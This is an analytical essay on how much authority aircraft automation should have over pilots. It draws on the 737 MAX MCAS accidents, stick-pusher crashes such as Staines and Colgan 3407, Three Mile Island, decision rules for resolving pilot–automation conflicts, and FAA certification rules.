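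The first explanation on Lion Air 610, unreliable airspeed, was correct but incomplete, and looking for its checklist kept the first officer busy. Research that the NTSB reviewed indicates that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, which delays responses or puts them in the wrong order. The NTSB compares the accidents with Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly.

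MCAS's behaviour also made the right checklist harder to recognize. A pilot who suspects runaway trim will naturally press the trim switch to see whether it works. In a classic runaway the trim keeps moving or soon moves again, but MCAS stopped and the stabilizer moved as the pilot commanded. Suppose that one runaway in ten would respond this well, whereas ordinary automatic trim nearly always does. Each successful correction then divides the odds of a runaway by about ten, so even a pilot who reasoned perfectly would at first become less suspicious. The nose-down trim later returned, which was evidence of a runaway, but this happened after a pause and while the pilot was busy with other work.

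Pilots were used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself after take-off because of the Speed Trim function, so a turning wheel did not prove that anything was wrong. On Lion Air 610, while the captain was countering MCAS, his own nose-up trim also turned the wheel, and for longer in total than MCAS did.

Psychologists call this kind of encounter an automation surprise. *Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes operators who ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in. The Loganair commander experienced this when he thought lightning had disconnected the autopilot. A pilot who is confused about the mode can discover the mistake by looking at the mode display, but the MAX crews had no display for MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots had never heard of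 it.

In *Automation Surprise in Aviation*, Dehais, Peysakhovich, Scannella and colleagues (2015) put 16 pilots in a moving flight simulator, made the autopilot act against their intentions and tracked their eyes. The conflict absorbed the pilots' attention and led them to search the instruments excessively and inefficiently. The researchers then built a system that detected silent changes of autopilot mode and displayed a message explaining the autopilot's behaviour. It appeared to help when they tried it with seven participants and three kinds of conflict.

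The experiment was small, and its explanatory messages were a proof of concept. But it found that noticing a conflict and understanding it were separate steps, which bears directly on the assumption that pilots will recognize an uncommanded movement at once. Pilots who look harder for the cause may also take longer, since there may be no instrument that shows it.

### The NTSB's recommendations and what followed

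In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It placed part of the fault with the FAA, writing in its recommendation letter that the agency's guidance, which Boeing had followed, had the same weakness. The report covered the assessment process, and the NTSB noted that it did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

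The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first asked it to have Boeing re-examine every MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, consider all possible cockpit alerts, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The second extended this to other US-certified airliners, and the third asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators. The board also wanted the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and then write them into its rules and guidance. The last two recommendations asked the FAA to develop standards for diagnostic tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then to require their installation.

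Aerospace America reported that the FAA welcomed the recommendations and promised to review them. For the MAX, the FAA required new software, eight new or revised crew procedures and additional training. The FAA Technical Advisory Board had asked Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert an appropriate priority, because a faulty vane can set it off when the crew is busiest. That request was still unresolved when the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and it needed a longer-term commitment from Boeing.

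General methods took longer to develop. According to the FAA (2022), a special committee on certification had also advised that safety assessments should take better account of human–machine interaction, including skill-related errors. EASA published a memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments in 2022, but in May 2023 GAMA still described a lack of guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews with a structured method. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method could give the probability of human error for a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were unsatisfactory.

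### Realistic times and representative pilots

GAMA's group reviewed a dozen reports and other documents on the MAX and made 15 recommendations, three of which deal directly with crew response. The first is for a method to record, trace and validate manufacturers' assumptions about crews. Engineers would test a failure alone and in combination with other cockpit systems, including those the new design doesn't change. This would have exposed the gap in the MCAS tests, because a test of the trim alone could leave out the systems that produced the stick shaker and airspeed alerts.

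GAMA also wants manufacturers to demonstrate realistic response times for particular failures. The measured time would include recognition and reaction, under operational conditions and with the effect of surprise. If crews were slower than the assessment assumed, the manufacturer would take that into account in the design. Manufacturers could still start from standard figures but would have to validate them.

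The third proposal, from GAMA, is a method for choosing pilots for the tests who represent the eventual users in experience, training, language, culture and body size. Current guidance lets a manufacturer assume a qualified crew without defining one. The proposal would also define separate roles for test pilots and airline pilots. A test pilot is good at judging how an aircraft handles but may recognize a fault much faster than a first officer with a few hundred hours.

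A small test is inconclusive even if its pilots are representative. The FAA and Boeing tested the redesigned MAX with four airline crews. Even if all four had handled a given failure perfectly, the result would be statistically compatible with half of all crews mishandling it. Small tests are better at revealing a problem than at proving its absence, so a single crew that responds slowly deserves much more attention than the average.

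The proposals also don't settle who should control the evidence. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop the methods, whereas GAMA, whose working group was made up of specialists from manufacturers and avionics suppliers, assigns the task to industry. Manufacturers know their systems best, but they also benefit when pilots appear to react quickly. The majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged in December 2020 that, during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If pilots know beforehand what to expect, the test no longer measures how well they recognize a failure. Keeping the failure secret from the pilots, and having someone other than the manufacturer brief them, would prevent much of this problem.

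### Could trained crews have managed it?

Defenders of the original assumptions can point to the flight before Lion Air 610, whose crew landed safely with the same fault. After the first crash, a revised procedure also described the fault to later crews. On this view, the accidents exposed poor training more than poor design. The Congressional Research Service noted that the inquiries led to a wider discussion of pilots' training and qualifications around the world.

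But the captain on that flight reached for the cutout switches only after the third automatic movement, so the flight does not show the immediate recognition on which Boeing based its rating. If a crew had responded this way in a certification test, they would have saved the aircraft but disproved the four-second assumption.

The three flights together are even harder to reconcile with the safety target. If only one crew in 10,000 fails to manage the fault, the probability of two failures in three flights is about

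3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or three in 100 million. The flights were not fully independent, since two involved the same aircraft and airline, and other crews may have dealt with a similar fault without anyone noticing. But it would take about 20,000 such flights to make two failures unsurprising at that rate. The MAX had been in service for less than two years, so so many unnoticed successes are not credible.

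Better training could have improved the odds of recovery. Simulator practice might have taught the Ethiopian crew to restore the trim before using the cutout switches. The NTSB's later view that this crew could have recovered is consistent with its criticism of Boeing's assumptions, because a designer should not assume that every crew can recover from a failure just because a good crew may be able to.

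### The rule for the redesigned MAX

For the return to service, the FAA set a stricter requirement that continued safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a non-normal procedure (a checklist for when something has gone wrong). The designer can no longer classify a failure as less severe by assuming the crew will respond within a certain time.

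The FAA also applied the rule to failures other than false sensor readings. Boeing and the FAA jointly reviewed the MAX and found a flight control computer failure that was extremely remote but required timely action by the pilots. Boeing added the monitor between the two computers, which acts without waiting for the pilots, rather than trying to justify the response time or train crews to act faster. The maximum command limit on MCAS serves the same purpose, because it leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft even if they trim late or not at all.

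Pilots still have to fly the aircraft, interpret conflicting airspeeds and put up with a false stick shaker. The FAA Technical Advisory Board therefore recommended that pilots of every 737 model receive special training in understanding and using the trim system. Designers also couldn't apply a rule this strict to every failure on an aircraft. When an engine fails just after take-off, for example, the pilot has to use the rudder promptly, and no designer can make the loss of thrust gentler. But designers do choose how much authority an automatic function has, so they can keep a false command small enough for a slow crew to survive.

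## What if the automation is right and the operator is wrong?

If the automation is right, yielding to the operator can be fatal. Between 1972 and 2009, three airliner crews overpowered or switched off a stick pusher that was correctly responding to an approaching stall, and 170 people died. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, operators cut back emergency cooling that the reactor needed. A designer who concluded from MCAS that automation should always yield would make accidents like these more likely.

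### The Trident at Staines

On 18 June 1972, British European Airways flight 548, a Hawker Siddeley Trident, took off from London Heathrow for Brussels. It crashed near the town of Staines two and a half minutes after the pilots released the brakes, killing all 118 people on board.

The Trident had movable sections along the front edge of the wing, called droops, that let it fly more slowly without stalling when they were extended. Pilots were not to retract them below 225 knots, but on this flight somebody in the cockpit retracted them at 162 knots. That raised the stalling speed by about 30 knots, so the aircraft was suddenly about to stall at a speed that had been safe. The AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the causes and circumstances* (1973) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders.

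| Seconds after brake release | Event |
|---|---|
| 114 | A pilot moves the droop lever to "up" at 1,772 feet |
| 116 | First stick push; the autopilot disconnects and the nose drops |
| 124 | Second stick push |
| 127 | Third stick push |
| 128 | A pilot pulls the lever that disables the pusher |
| 150 | Impact |

Each push lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell, and the pusher released the column. But the elevator trim stayed where the autopilot had left it, so the angle of attack rose and the pusher acted again. Once the pusher was off, the aircraft pitched up and entered a deep stall, from which it could not recover at that height.

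The inquiry found that the crew could have saved the aircraft by extending the droops again before disabling the pusher, or by holding the column forward after a push, which did not require them to know what had gone wrong. In principle they could also have left the pusher to work alone until the speed reached 200 knots, although the inquiry did not believe any pilot would do that.

The crew was in a poor position to work out the cause. The captain had a heart condition, and the inquiry thought pain or illness was probably affecting his judgement. The co-pilot had flown only 29 hours as an airline co-pilot. On a normal approach to a stall, the stick shaker warns the pilots well before the pusher acts, but here the pusher followed the shaker by about half a second, along with a burst of lights and an autopilot alarm. Members of the inquiry tried the sequence in a simulator and missed the warning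 lights, even though they knew what was coming.

Some pilots also distrusted the system. A senior Trident captain told the inquiry that he used to ask his co-pilots what they would do if the stick shaker operated. More than half said they would disable the pusher, and fewer than a quarter said they would act to prevent a stall. After the accident, the airline questioned 21 captains whose co-pilots had faced real stall warnings, and all were satisfied with the response. The inquiry could not fully explain the difference, but the co-pilots may have thought the captain was testing them on a malfunction.

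The pusher's record did not justify this distrust. It acted only if the angle-of-attack probes on both sides indicated a stall, whereas the shaker needed only one probe. AAIB lists ten stick pushes on the airline's Tridents between 1965 and 1973, eight of them in flight. Four of those eight were certainly genuine and a fifth very probably was. Of the three false ones, two occurred on the same aircraft in February 1966 and the third came after the Staines accident. At the time of the accident, there had been no false push in flight for more than six years.

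Another Trident crew had nearly made the same mistake in May 1970, when the equivalent devices on their aircraft retracted too early after take-off from Heathrow. The pusher acted twice. The captain decided the warning was false, and the co-pilot was turning to disable the pusher when he noticed the gauge and extended the devices again. The captain's report did not mention that they had nearly disabled the pusher. The airline looked for a mechanical fault, found none and closed the case. It also had a confidential report of a similar incident in 1968, probably involving the same captain, but its index did not include confidential reports, and nobody in the safety branch connected the two.

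### Two crews who pulled against the pusher

The Trident's crew disabled the pusher. In the two later accidents, the pilots left it on and pulled against it.

On 14 October 2004, two pilots were flying an empty Pinnacle Airlines regional jet, flight 3701, to Minneapolis. They climbed to 41,000 feet, the aircraft's maximum operating altitude, and the captain told a controller they had decided "to have a little fun". The autopilot held a steady rate of climb over the last 4,000 feet while the airspeed fell from 203 to 163 knots. The aircraft kept slowing at 41,000 feet, and the stick shaker started at 150 knots.

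The NTSB's accident report records four stick pushes within about 12 seconds. The NTSB found that the crew countered the pusher and did not let the aircraft recover. After the third push, the nose fell from 7 degrees above the horizon to 20 degrees below. It then swung up to 29 degrees above, and the angle of attack passed 27 degrees, the most the sensor could measure. The fourth push could not stop this movement. The alternating pushes and pulls may have made the swings larger. If so, a device that acts, releases and acts again has a disadvantage even when every action is correct.

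The aircraft stalled, rolled to 82 degrees and lost both engines. The pilots regained control at 34,000 feet but could not restart the engines, and they died when the aircraft crashed in Jefferson City, Missouri, about 20 minutes after the stall. The pusher had also acted a few seconds after take-off, when the pilots pulled the nose up to 22 degrees.

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was slowing on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The crew did not notice how far the speed had fallen, although the speed display had a red and black bar to show this. According to the NTSB, the stick shaker starts when the speed reaches the top of this bar. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions that made the shaker start at a higher speed, but they did not take this into account, so they may not have realized that the warning had come early and left them a good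 margin.

The captain responded to the stick shaker by pulling back on the control column. The stick pusher activated three times, and he pulled against it each time. According to the FAA's accident summary, *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, he pulled the column fully back and put the aircraft into an unrecoverable stall. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The NTSB concluded that the captain did not recognize the pusher's action as a proper part of stall recovery. It found his inputs inconsistent with his training but consistent with startle and confusion. A startled pilot can therefore pull hard and keep pulling without exercising judgement.

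### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had much more time and acted on a reasoned but mistaken view of the reactor. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open, so coolant escaped and the pressure fell. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

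About two and a half minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The valve kept leaking for more than two hours before anyone closed off the pipe. About half of the reactor core melted.

The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to absorb changes in pressure. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. When the level rose, they thought the system held too much water, but steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. A light on the control panel also seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had ended. The operators gave too little weight to the low pressure, which pointed to a leak.

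The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. The rule that nuclear protection must run to completion would not have prevented this mistake, because it still allows operators to stop the protection deliberately.

As with the Trident, there had been an earlier warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at its manufacturer then urged the company to warn customers against cutting the cooling too early, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

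After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of this type to keep the injection running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but only after measurements had ruled out the error made in the accident.

### Who should have the final word?

Aviation has traditionally given the pilot final authority. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, Billings (1991) argues that the pilot must be in command of the flight because the pilot is responsible for its safety. He accepts that human error is the dominant cause of accidents, but wants automation to make the system more tolerant of errors instead of taking the decision away from the pilot. He gives the example of ground-proximity warnings, which only alert the pilot. After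 US airliners began carrying them in 1975, accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply.

The pilots' federation IFALPA takes a similar position. It wants pilots to be able to instantly override or disengage any system that influences the aircraft's flight path, speed or energy, and to keep ultimate authority. The strongest support for this view comes from faults that the designers did not foresee, since a pilot may recognize that a descent makes no sense even if the computers' monitors detect nothing wrong. But the same freedom let the Trident's crew disable their stick pusher and the Colgan captain overpower his by pulling back.

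The hard limits on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft can help pilots in an emergency. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the sidestick fully back without judging how close the wing is to a stall, because the computers hold the aircraft at the highest angle of attack they allow. With working sensors, a panicked pull like the Colgan captain's would produce nearly the maximum lift instead of a stall.

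When the sensor data is false, the same limit works against the pilot. In 2014, two frozen vanes made a Lufthansa A321 lower its nose. The pilots could slow the descent with the sidestick but could not stop the computers from pushing the nose down. They regained normal control by switching off part of the air data system, which put the aircraft into a control law without that protection. Crews therefore still need a way to turn off a hard limit, and they need to know how to use it.

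Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have soft limits, which pilots can override with extra force. Supporters of this approach often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered from the dive with a pull of about 5 g, twice the load Boeing had designed the aircraft to take in normal service. They damaged it badly but landed in San Francisco. A hard limit might have prevented that pull, though envelope protection might also have prevented the dive. Billings also cites the accident, but because the automation had reached its limits and the crew either received no warning or did not notice.

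Soft limits rely on the assumption that a pilot who pulls hard has a good reason. Requiring extra force filters out accidental and half-hearted inputs, but a frightened pilot may pull hard even when it is a mistake.

A fourth position is that authority should depend on the situation. The engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argued in 2012 that a machine may sometimes take control without the human's instruction, and used probability theory to show when this would be safer. Inagaki had earlier studied engine failures during take-off. Above a certain speed the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway, so the crew must continue the take-off. If an engine fails well below this speed, the pilot has time to consider whether the warning is genuine. If it fails a second or so before the aircraft reaches that speed, a human decision may come too late, and in Inagaki's model it can be better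 to let the automation decide.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, base the transfer of authority on how much control the aircraft has left. For a control surface that has moved by u out of a possible u_max, the remaining fraction is

1 − |u|/u_max

An elevator that has used 12 of its 15 degrees of travel has 0.2 of its range left. Existing autopilots often disengage only when they can no longer compensate, which returns control to the pilot at the worst moment. In one of the proposed designs, the pilot monitors the remaining capacity and takes over before it runs out. In the other, the pilot stays in a supervisory role and gives the autopilot an estimate of the damage. Both improved control in simulator trials with an airline pilot and several university students. The trials show how to time a handover better, but they involved a weakened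 control surface, which gave the pilot and autopilot no reason to disagree, so they don't show how to settle a dispute about whether the aircraft is stalling.

### A rule for deciding

Let q be the probability that the automation is right. (The earlier rule for shutdowns used q for the opposite, the probability that it would act wrongly.) Let Y be the harm of yielding when the automation is right, and K the harm of keeping on when it is wrong. The automation should prevail when

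qY > (1 − q)K

or, put another way, when q is greater than K/(K + Y).

If persisting when wrong would do as much harm as yielding when right, the automation should persist whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If persisting when wrong would do 100 times as much harm, the probability q that the automation is right has to exceed 0.99 for it to persist. The original MCAS was closer to the second case, because the aircraft could fly safely without it but not with repeated false commands.

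The rule also explains why limiting a function's authority is useful. If the operator can always survive a function's mistakes, much less certainty is needed to justify letting it act. For example, the redesigned MCAS can no longer move the stabilizer beyond what the pilots can counter with the column, so K is far smaller than before. If K falls from 100 to 10 while Y stays at 100, the required q falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

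Suppose, using invented figures, that a stick pusher acts at 1,500 feet, where either mistake would probably destroy the aircraft, so Y and K are both 100. Nine out of ten pushes on this aircraft type are genuine, so q is 0.9. The expected harm is 0.9 × 100 = 90 from yielding and 0.1 × 100 = 10 from persisting, so the pusher should persist.

Suppose the pilot now pulls back, and that pilots resist 90 per cent of false pushes and, because of startle, 30 per cent of genuine ones. The pull is three times as likely if the push is false, so the odds that the push is genuine fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and q falls to 0.75. The pusher should still prevail, though by a smaller margin.

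If the pilot also pulls against the second and third pushes, the odds should not be divided by three each time, because a pilot who has mistaken a stall for a malfunction will resist the second push for the same reason as the first. Dividing each time would be correct if a different pilot, with no knowledge of the others, had judged each push. In the extreme case, where anyone who resists once will resist every time, three pulls have the same probability as one, 30 per cent if the pushes are genuine and 90 per cent if they are false, so the later pulls add no information.

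| Pulls against the pusher | q if each pull were independent | q if one misunderstanding causes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

A designer who used the middle column would make the pusher stop pushing by the third pull, when it was probably still right. Real cases fall between the two columns. A pilot who still resists after having time to check the instruments provides some new evidence. So does a second pilot with separate instruments, although two pilots who hear the same alarms can misunderstand the situation in the same way.

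The result depends heavily on the starting figures. About five in eight of all airborne pushes on the airline's Tridents were genuine. On that record, a single pull would reduce q to about 0.36, and the pusher should yield. A designer who counted only the years after February 1966, when there were no false pushes before the accident, would start with a much higher q and could reach the opposite conclusion. The share of genuine pushes that pilots resist matters just as much. If it were 80 per cent instead of 30, a pull would hardly change the odds.

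The aircraft's response to the automation is often better evidence of whether the automation is right than the pilot's response is. If the angle of attack is really too high, lowering the nose should bring the reading back below the limit. Suppose this happens after 95 per cent of genuine pushes but only 5 per cent of false ones. One such response multiplies the odds that the push is genuine by 19, which would raise q from 0.75 to about 0.98. At Staines the reading fell after each push, so the pushes stopped. On the MCAS accident flights, the false reading stayed above the limit however far the nose went down.

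An oscillating sensor can pass this test by chance, and a genuine stall can fail it if the aircraft does not respond, as with the last push on the Pinnacle flight. But the test would have distinguished the Trident's pusher from the original MCAS, even though the pilots' resistance looked much the same in both cases.

### An F-16 system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, flies an F-16 away from the ground if the pilot does not. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and continuously calculates the latest moment a recovery could begin. When only about a second and a half remains, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. At 650 knots, the aircraft covers about 500 metres in a second and a half. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, and gets control back once the aircraft is on a safe path.

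Its developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Waiting so long serves the first two requirements, because an alert pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so already. For the same reason, q is very high by the time the system acts. K is low, since an unnecessary pull-up at the last moment usually does little more than interrupt a manoeuvre, and Y is the loss of the pilot and the aircraft. The rule therefore favours acting by a wide margin, even though the system yields if the pilot objects.

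The US Air Force began using Auto-GCAS on its F-16s in 2014. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In one recorded case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a supersonic dive. Lockheed Martin began adding it to the F-35 in 2019.

These are individual rescues, so they are unusually direct evidence that the system works. However, the count comes from the manufacturer and provides little evidence about disputes over control. Many of the pilots were unconscious, and so did not resist, or had lost track of the aircraft's attitude. A conscious pilot who was convinced that the system was wrong could still cancel a correct recovery.

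### A light-aircraft system that escalates

Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection, for light aircraft, treats repeated activation as a sign that the pilot is in trouble. If the aircraft banks beyond about 45 degrees, pitches too far up or down, or goes too fast while the pilot is flying by hand, the autopilot's motors gently push the controls back towards normal flight. The pilot can overpower them, or suspend the function by holding a button on the control column. In a bank, the push stops once the angle has fallen to about 30 degrees, an example of hysteresis.

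The system also switches on the autopilot if it has been pushing for a total of more than 10 of the last 20 seconds. The autopilot engages in a mode that levels the wings and holds the aircraft steady. So if a pilot pulls against the force for 11 seconds, the autopilot engages, whereas pulling hard on an airliner's column would normally disengage it.

The reasoning suits a light aircraft, because a common way to lose control of one is to fly into cloud, become disoriented and hold a steepening turn that feels level. A disoriented pilot may keep resisting a correct push, so continued resistance is fairly good evidence of disorientation and only weak evidence of a fault in the automation. A pilot who is banking steeply on purpose can hold the button, which shows intent more clearly than force does.

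The gentle force keeps K small. If a faulty attitude sensor triggered the escalation, the pilot could still overpower the motors or disconnect the autopilot. The same logic would have been disastrous in the original MCAS, because that function could do far more harm and the pilots had no equivalent button.

### An arbiter that chooses by situation

Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, propose replacing MCAS with a version that favours neither the pilot nor the automation in advance. They argue that Boeing went from one mistake to the opposite one. The original MCAS overrode the pilot even when a sensor was faulty, and the redesigned version gives way to the pilot even when the pilot is causing a stall.

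The proposed arbiter makes two estimates of the angle of attack without reading it directly from the vanes, one from the aircraft's motion relative to the air and the other from lift, Mach number and altitude. If they agree, it compares them with each vane's reading and discards any reading that differs by more than normal sensor noise. If a remaining reading indicates a stall, the function trims the nose down, and may do so repeatedly. If no reading passes the check, the function does nothing.

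The researchers tested all three versions in a flight simulation program, adding sensor errors in some runs and a dangerous pitch-up by the pilot in others. The table gives the point at which the simulated aircraft could no longer recover.

| Test | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane stuck at a fixed angle | 17° | No failure | No failure |
| Constant error added to one vane | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
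| Pilot pitches up too far, then reacts after 5 seconds | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Pilot pitches up to 50°, then reacts late | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

The arbiter matched the redesigned MCAS on sensor faults and the original on pilot-induced stalls. It gave the pilot 1.7 seconds longer to react than the redesigned version did, an increase of 44 per cent. Even with the arbiter, the aircraft was generally lost when the pilot took more than about six seconds to react.

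The tests are less convincing on the central question, conflict between the pilot and the automation. The simulated pilot was a script that pitched the aircraft up, waited and then began a correct recovery. It never kept pulling, as the Colgan captain did, or switched the function off, as the Trident's crew did. The arbiter also does not use the pilot's inputs as evidence. It improves the check on whether the sensors are reliable, and if they pass and show a stall, it can act repeatedly.

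Curran and colleagues also rebuilt both Boeing versions from public information, so the exact limits may not match the real aircraft. Their tabulated sensor tests put an error on only one vane, which the redesigned MCAS already handles by comparing the two. They claim that the arbiter would also cope if both vanes were wrong in the same way, which is plausible because its estimates come from other measurements. But their claim that such an error could never go unnoticed is too strong, because ice or a damaged air-data system could affect the vanes and the airspeed together.

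The comparison also judges MCAS on stall recovery, a task that regulators do not assign to it. The 737 MAX has MCAS to keep the column forces acceptable, and pilots are supposed to recover from a stall themselves. Repeated nose-down trim may help a simulated pilot who reacts late, but false commands could again accumulate if the arbiter accepted a bad reading. The proposal would therefore still need a cumulative limit and a way for the crew to switch it off. Its designers accept the need for the off switch, even though a mistaken crew could use it to defeat the arbiter when the arbiter was right.

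## What do aviation certification rules require?

Under a US rule adopted in 2006, an autopilot or automatic thrust system must not create a potential hazard when pilots override it. MCAS was neither type of system. It worked with the autopilot off and came under older rules on flight controls, stability augmentation and system safety. Those rules required that pilots be able to counter a failure, but none expressly addressed a function that acts again after pilots counter it.

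### From Nagoya to the override rule

The FAA long regarded the autopilot as a convenience that reduced pilots' workload without relieving them of responsibility for the flight path. In its 1968 guidance, the agency expected at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. According to the FAA policy statement *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, that guidance dealt mainly with the effects of autopilot failures. It largely left out situations like the one at Nagoya in 1994, where the first officer was pushing against a working autopilot.

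In the year of the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a Human Factors Team with members from the agency, the European authorities and universities. The team's June 1996 report covered cockpit automation design, training and regulation. It listed autopilot problems including interactions with pilots that left the aircraft dangerously out of trim, attempted manoeuvres that pilots would not expect, and flight manuals that explained too little about what the autopilot could do.

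The FAA proposed an interim policy in August 1999 and issued it in February 2001, while an advisory committee worked on the regulation. The policy was not binding and had no clause on pilots who override an autopilot. It mainly addressed autopilots that disconnect suddenly and leave the pilot with a badly trimmed aircraft, for example after ice has slowly built up on the wings. It called for an alert before this happened, as does the "bark before bite" advice in the current guidance.

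The override rule came with the 2006 amendment of section 25.1329. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) cites several accidents and incidents from the previous 15 years that began when a pilot overrode an engaged autopilot or related system. In one case, in July 1996, an American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The aircraft pitched abruptly, with a load of 2.3 g, and four people were injured. The NTSB then recommended that new autopilots be designed to prevent such upsets when pilots move the controls.

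The notice also links Nagoya to an NTSB recommendation about autopilot failures that tilt the aircraft too slowly for the crew to notice. This appears to be a mistake, because the recommendation's number, A-92-035, dates it to 1992, before the Nagoya accident. The FAA's policy statement ties the same concern to a 1991 incident in which an airliner rolled into a steep bank and lost nearly 10,000 feet. Nagoya still supports the rule, but as an example of a conflict with a working autopilot.

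### Why an override counts as normal

Dassault, a French aircraft manufacturer, objected to the FAA treating an override as a normal event. It supported reasonable protection against overrides but argued that pilots were responsible for knowing their systems and using the proper procedures. The FAA replied that pilots do not always disconnect the autopilot before moving the controls. They may have to avoid another aircraft, or they may want to "assist" an autopilot that seems to be performing poorly, and the result has to be safe in both cases.

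This classification affects how large a jolt the autopilot may cause when it disengages. In normal conditions the limit is a minor transient, which may cause some physical discomfort or slightly more work for the crew. In rare or non-normal conditions the limit is a significant transient, which may cause non-fatal injuries but must not require exceptional skill or strength to recover from. Because an override is a normal event, an autopilot that disengages when a pilot pushes against it must cause no more than a minor transient.

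Paragraph (l) of eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* says that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. As of June 2026, the paragraph still had its 2006 wording. Paragraph (m) applies the same standard to automatic thrust and requires that pilots be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force. Neither paragraph gives a permitted probability, so on a plain reading a manufacturer cannot satisfy them by showing that the hazard would be rare.

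Other parts of section 25.1329 rely more on the crew. Paragraph (g) prohibits hazardous deviations from the flight path, even after a malfunction, but assumes that the pilot begins to correct them within a reasonable time. Paragraph (i) requires the system to indicate its current mode and any change of mode, and the position of a switch does not count as an indication.

The amendment covered new designs and some changes to existing ones. A manufacturer making a significant change could still be excused from individual paragraphs if it showed that complying with them was impractical. European authorities adopted an equivalent standard, but the Saab 2000 that dived towards the sea in 2014 was an older design and kept its original autopilot logic.

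### Did the override rule reach MCAS?

The Federal Register notice defines a flight guidance system as the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director, together with their displays and alerts. It describes the autopilot as "automated airplane maneuvering and handling capabilities". On its own, that phrase could include MCAS.

The rest of the section does not fit MCAS, however. Each pilot must have a button to disengage the autopilot and must receive a warning when it disengages, requirements that make sense only for a function pilots can engage and disengage. Under the notice, any equipment that stays attached to the flight controls when the flight guidance system is not in use is part of the flight controls and falls under rules such as section 25.671. By the same reasoning, MCAS would fall under those rules, since it operated only in manual flight.

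The FAA's list of rules that applied to the redesigned aircraft's software changes is consistent with this reading. It includes paragraph (d) of section 25.1329, which covers jolts when the autopilot disengages, but not paragraph (l). Paragraph (d) was relevant because Boeing changed the autopilot as well as MCAS. In most modes without built-in speed protection, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stick shaker starts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had noticed that the original autopilot stayed engaged in this situation, and could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with section 25.1329.

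If paragraph (l) had applied to MCAS, it would have addressed only part of the problem. It covers conflicts like those on both accident flights, where pilots pulled hard on the column while MCAS trimmed against them. But the paragraph refers to a force on the flight controls, and MCAS reset when a pilot released the thumb-operated trim switch. A function could yield to every pull on the column, as the paragraph requires, and still re-arm each time the pilot used the trim switch.

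### The rules that did apply

Section 25.672 covers stability augmentation and other automatic systems, such as MCAS, that an aircraft needs to meet the rules on its flying characteristics. Paragraph (a) requires that pilots receive a clear warning of any failure that could become unsafe if they were unaware of it. Paragraph (c) requires that the aircraft remain safely controllable after any single failure of the system, even at the most critical approved speed or altitude.

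Paragraph (b) comes closest to an override rule for augmentation systems. It requires that pilots be able to make the "initial counteraction" of a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. A single MCAS command could pass this test, because pilots could counter it with the control column. The paragraph does not cover further commands that the system issues after pilots counter the first.

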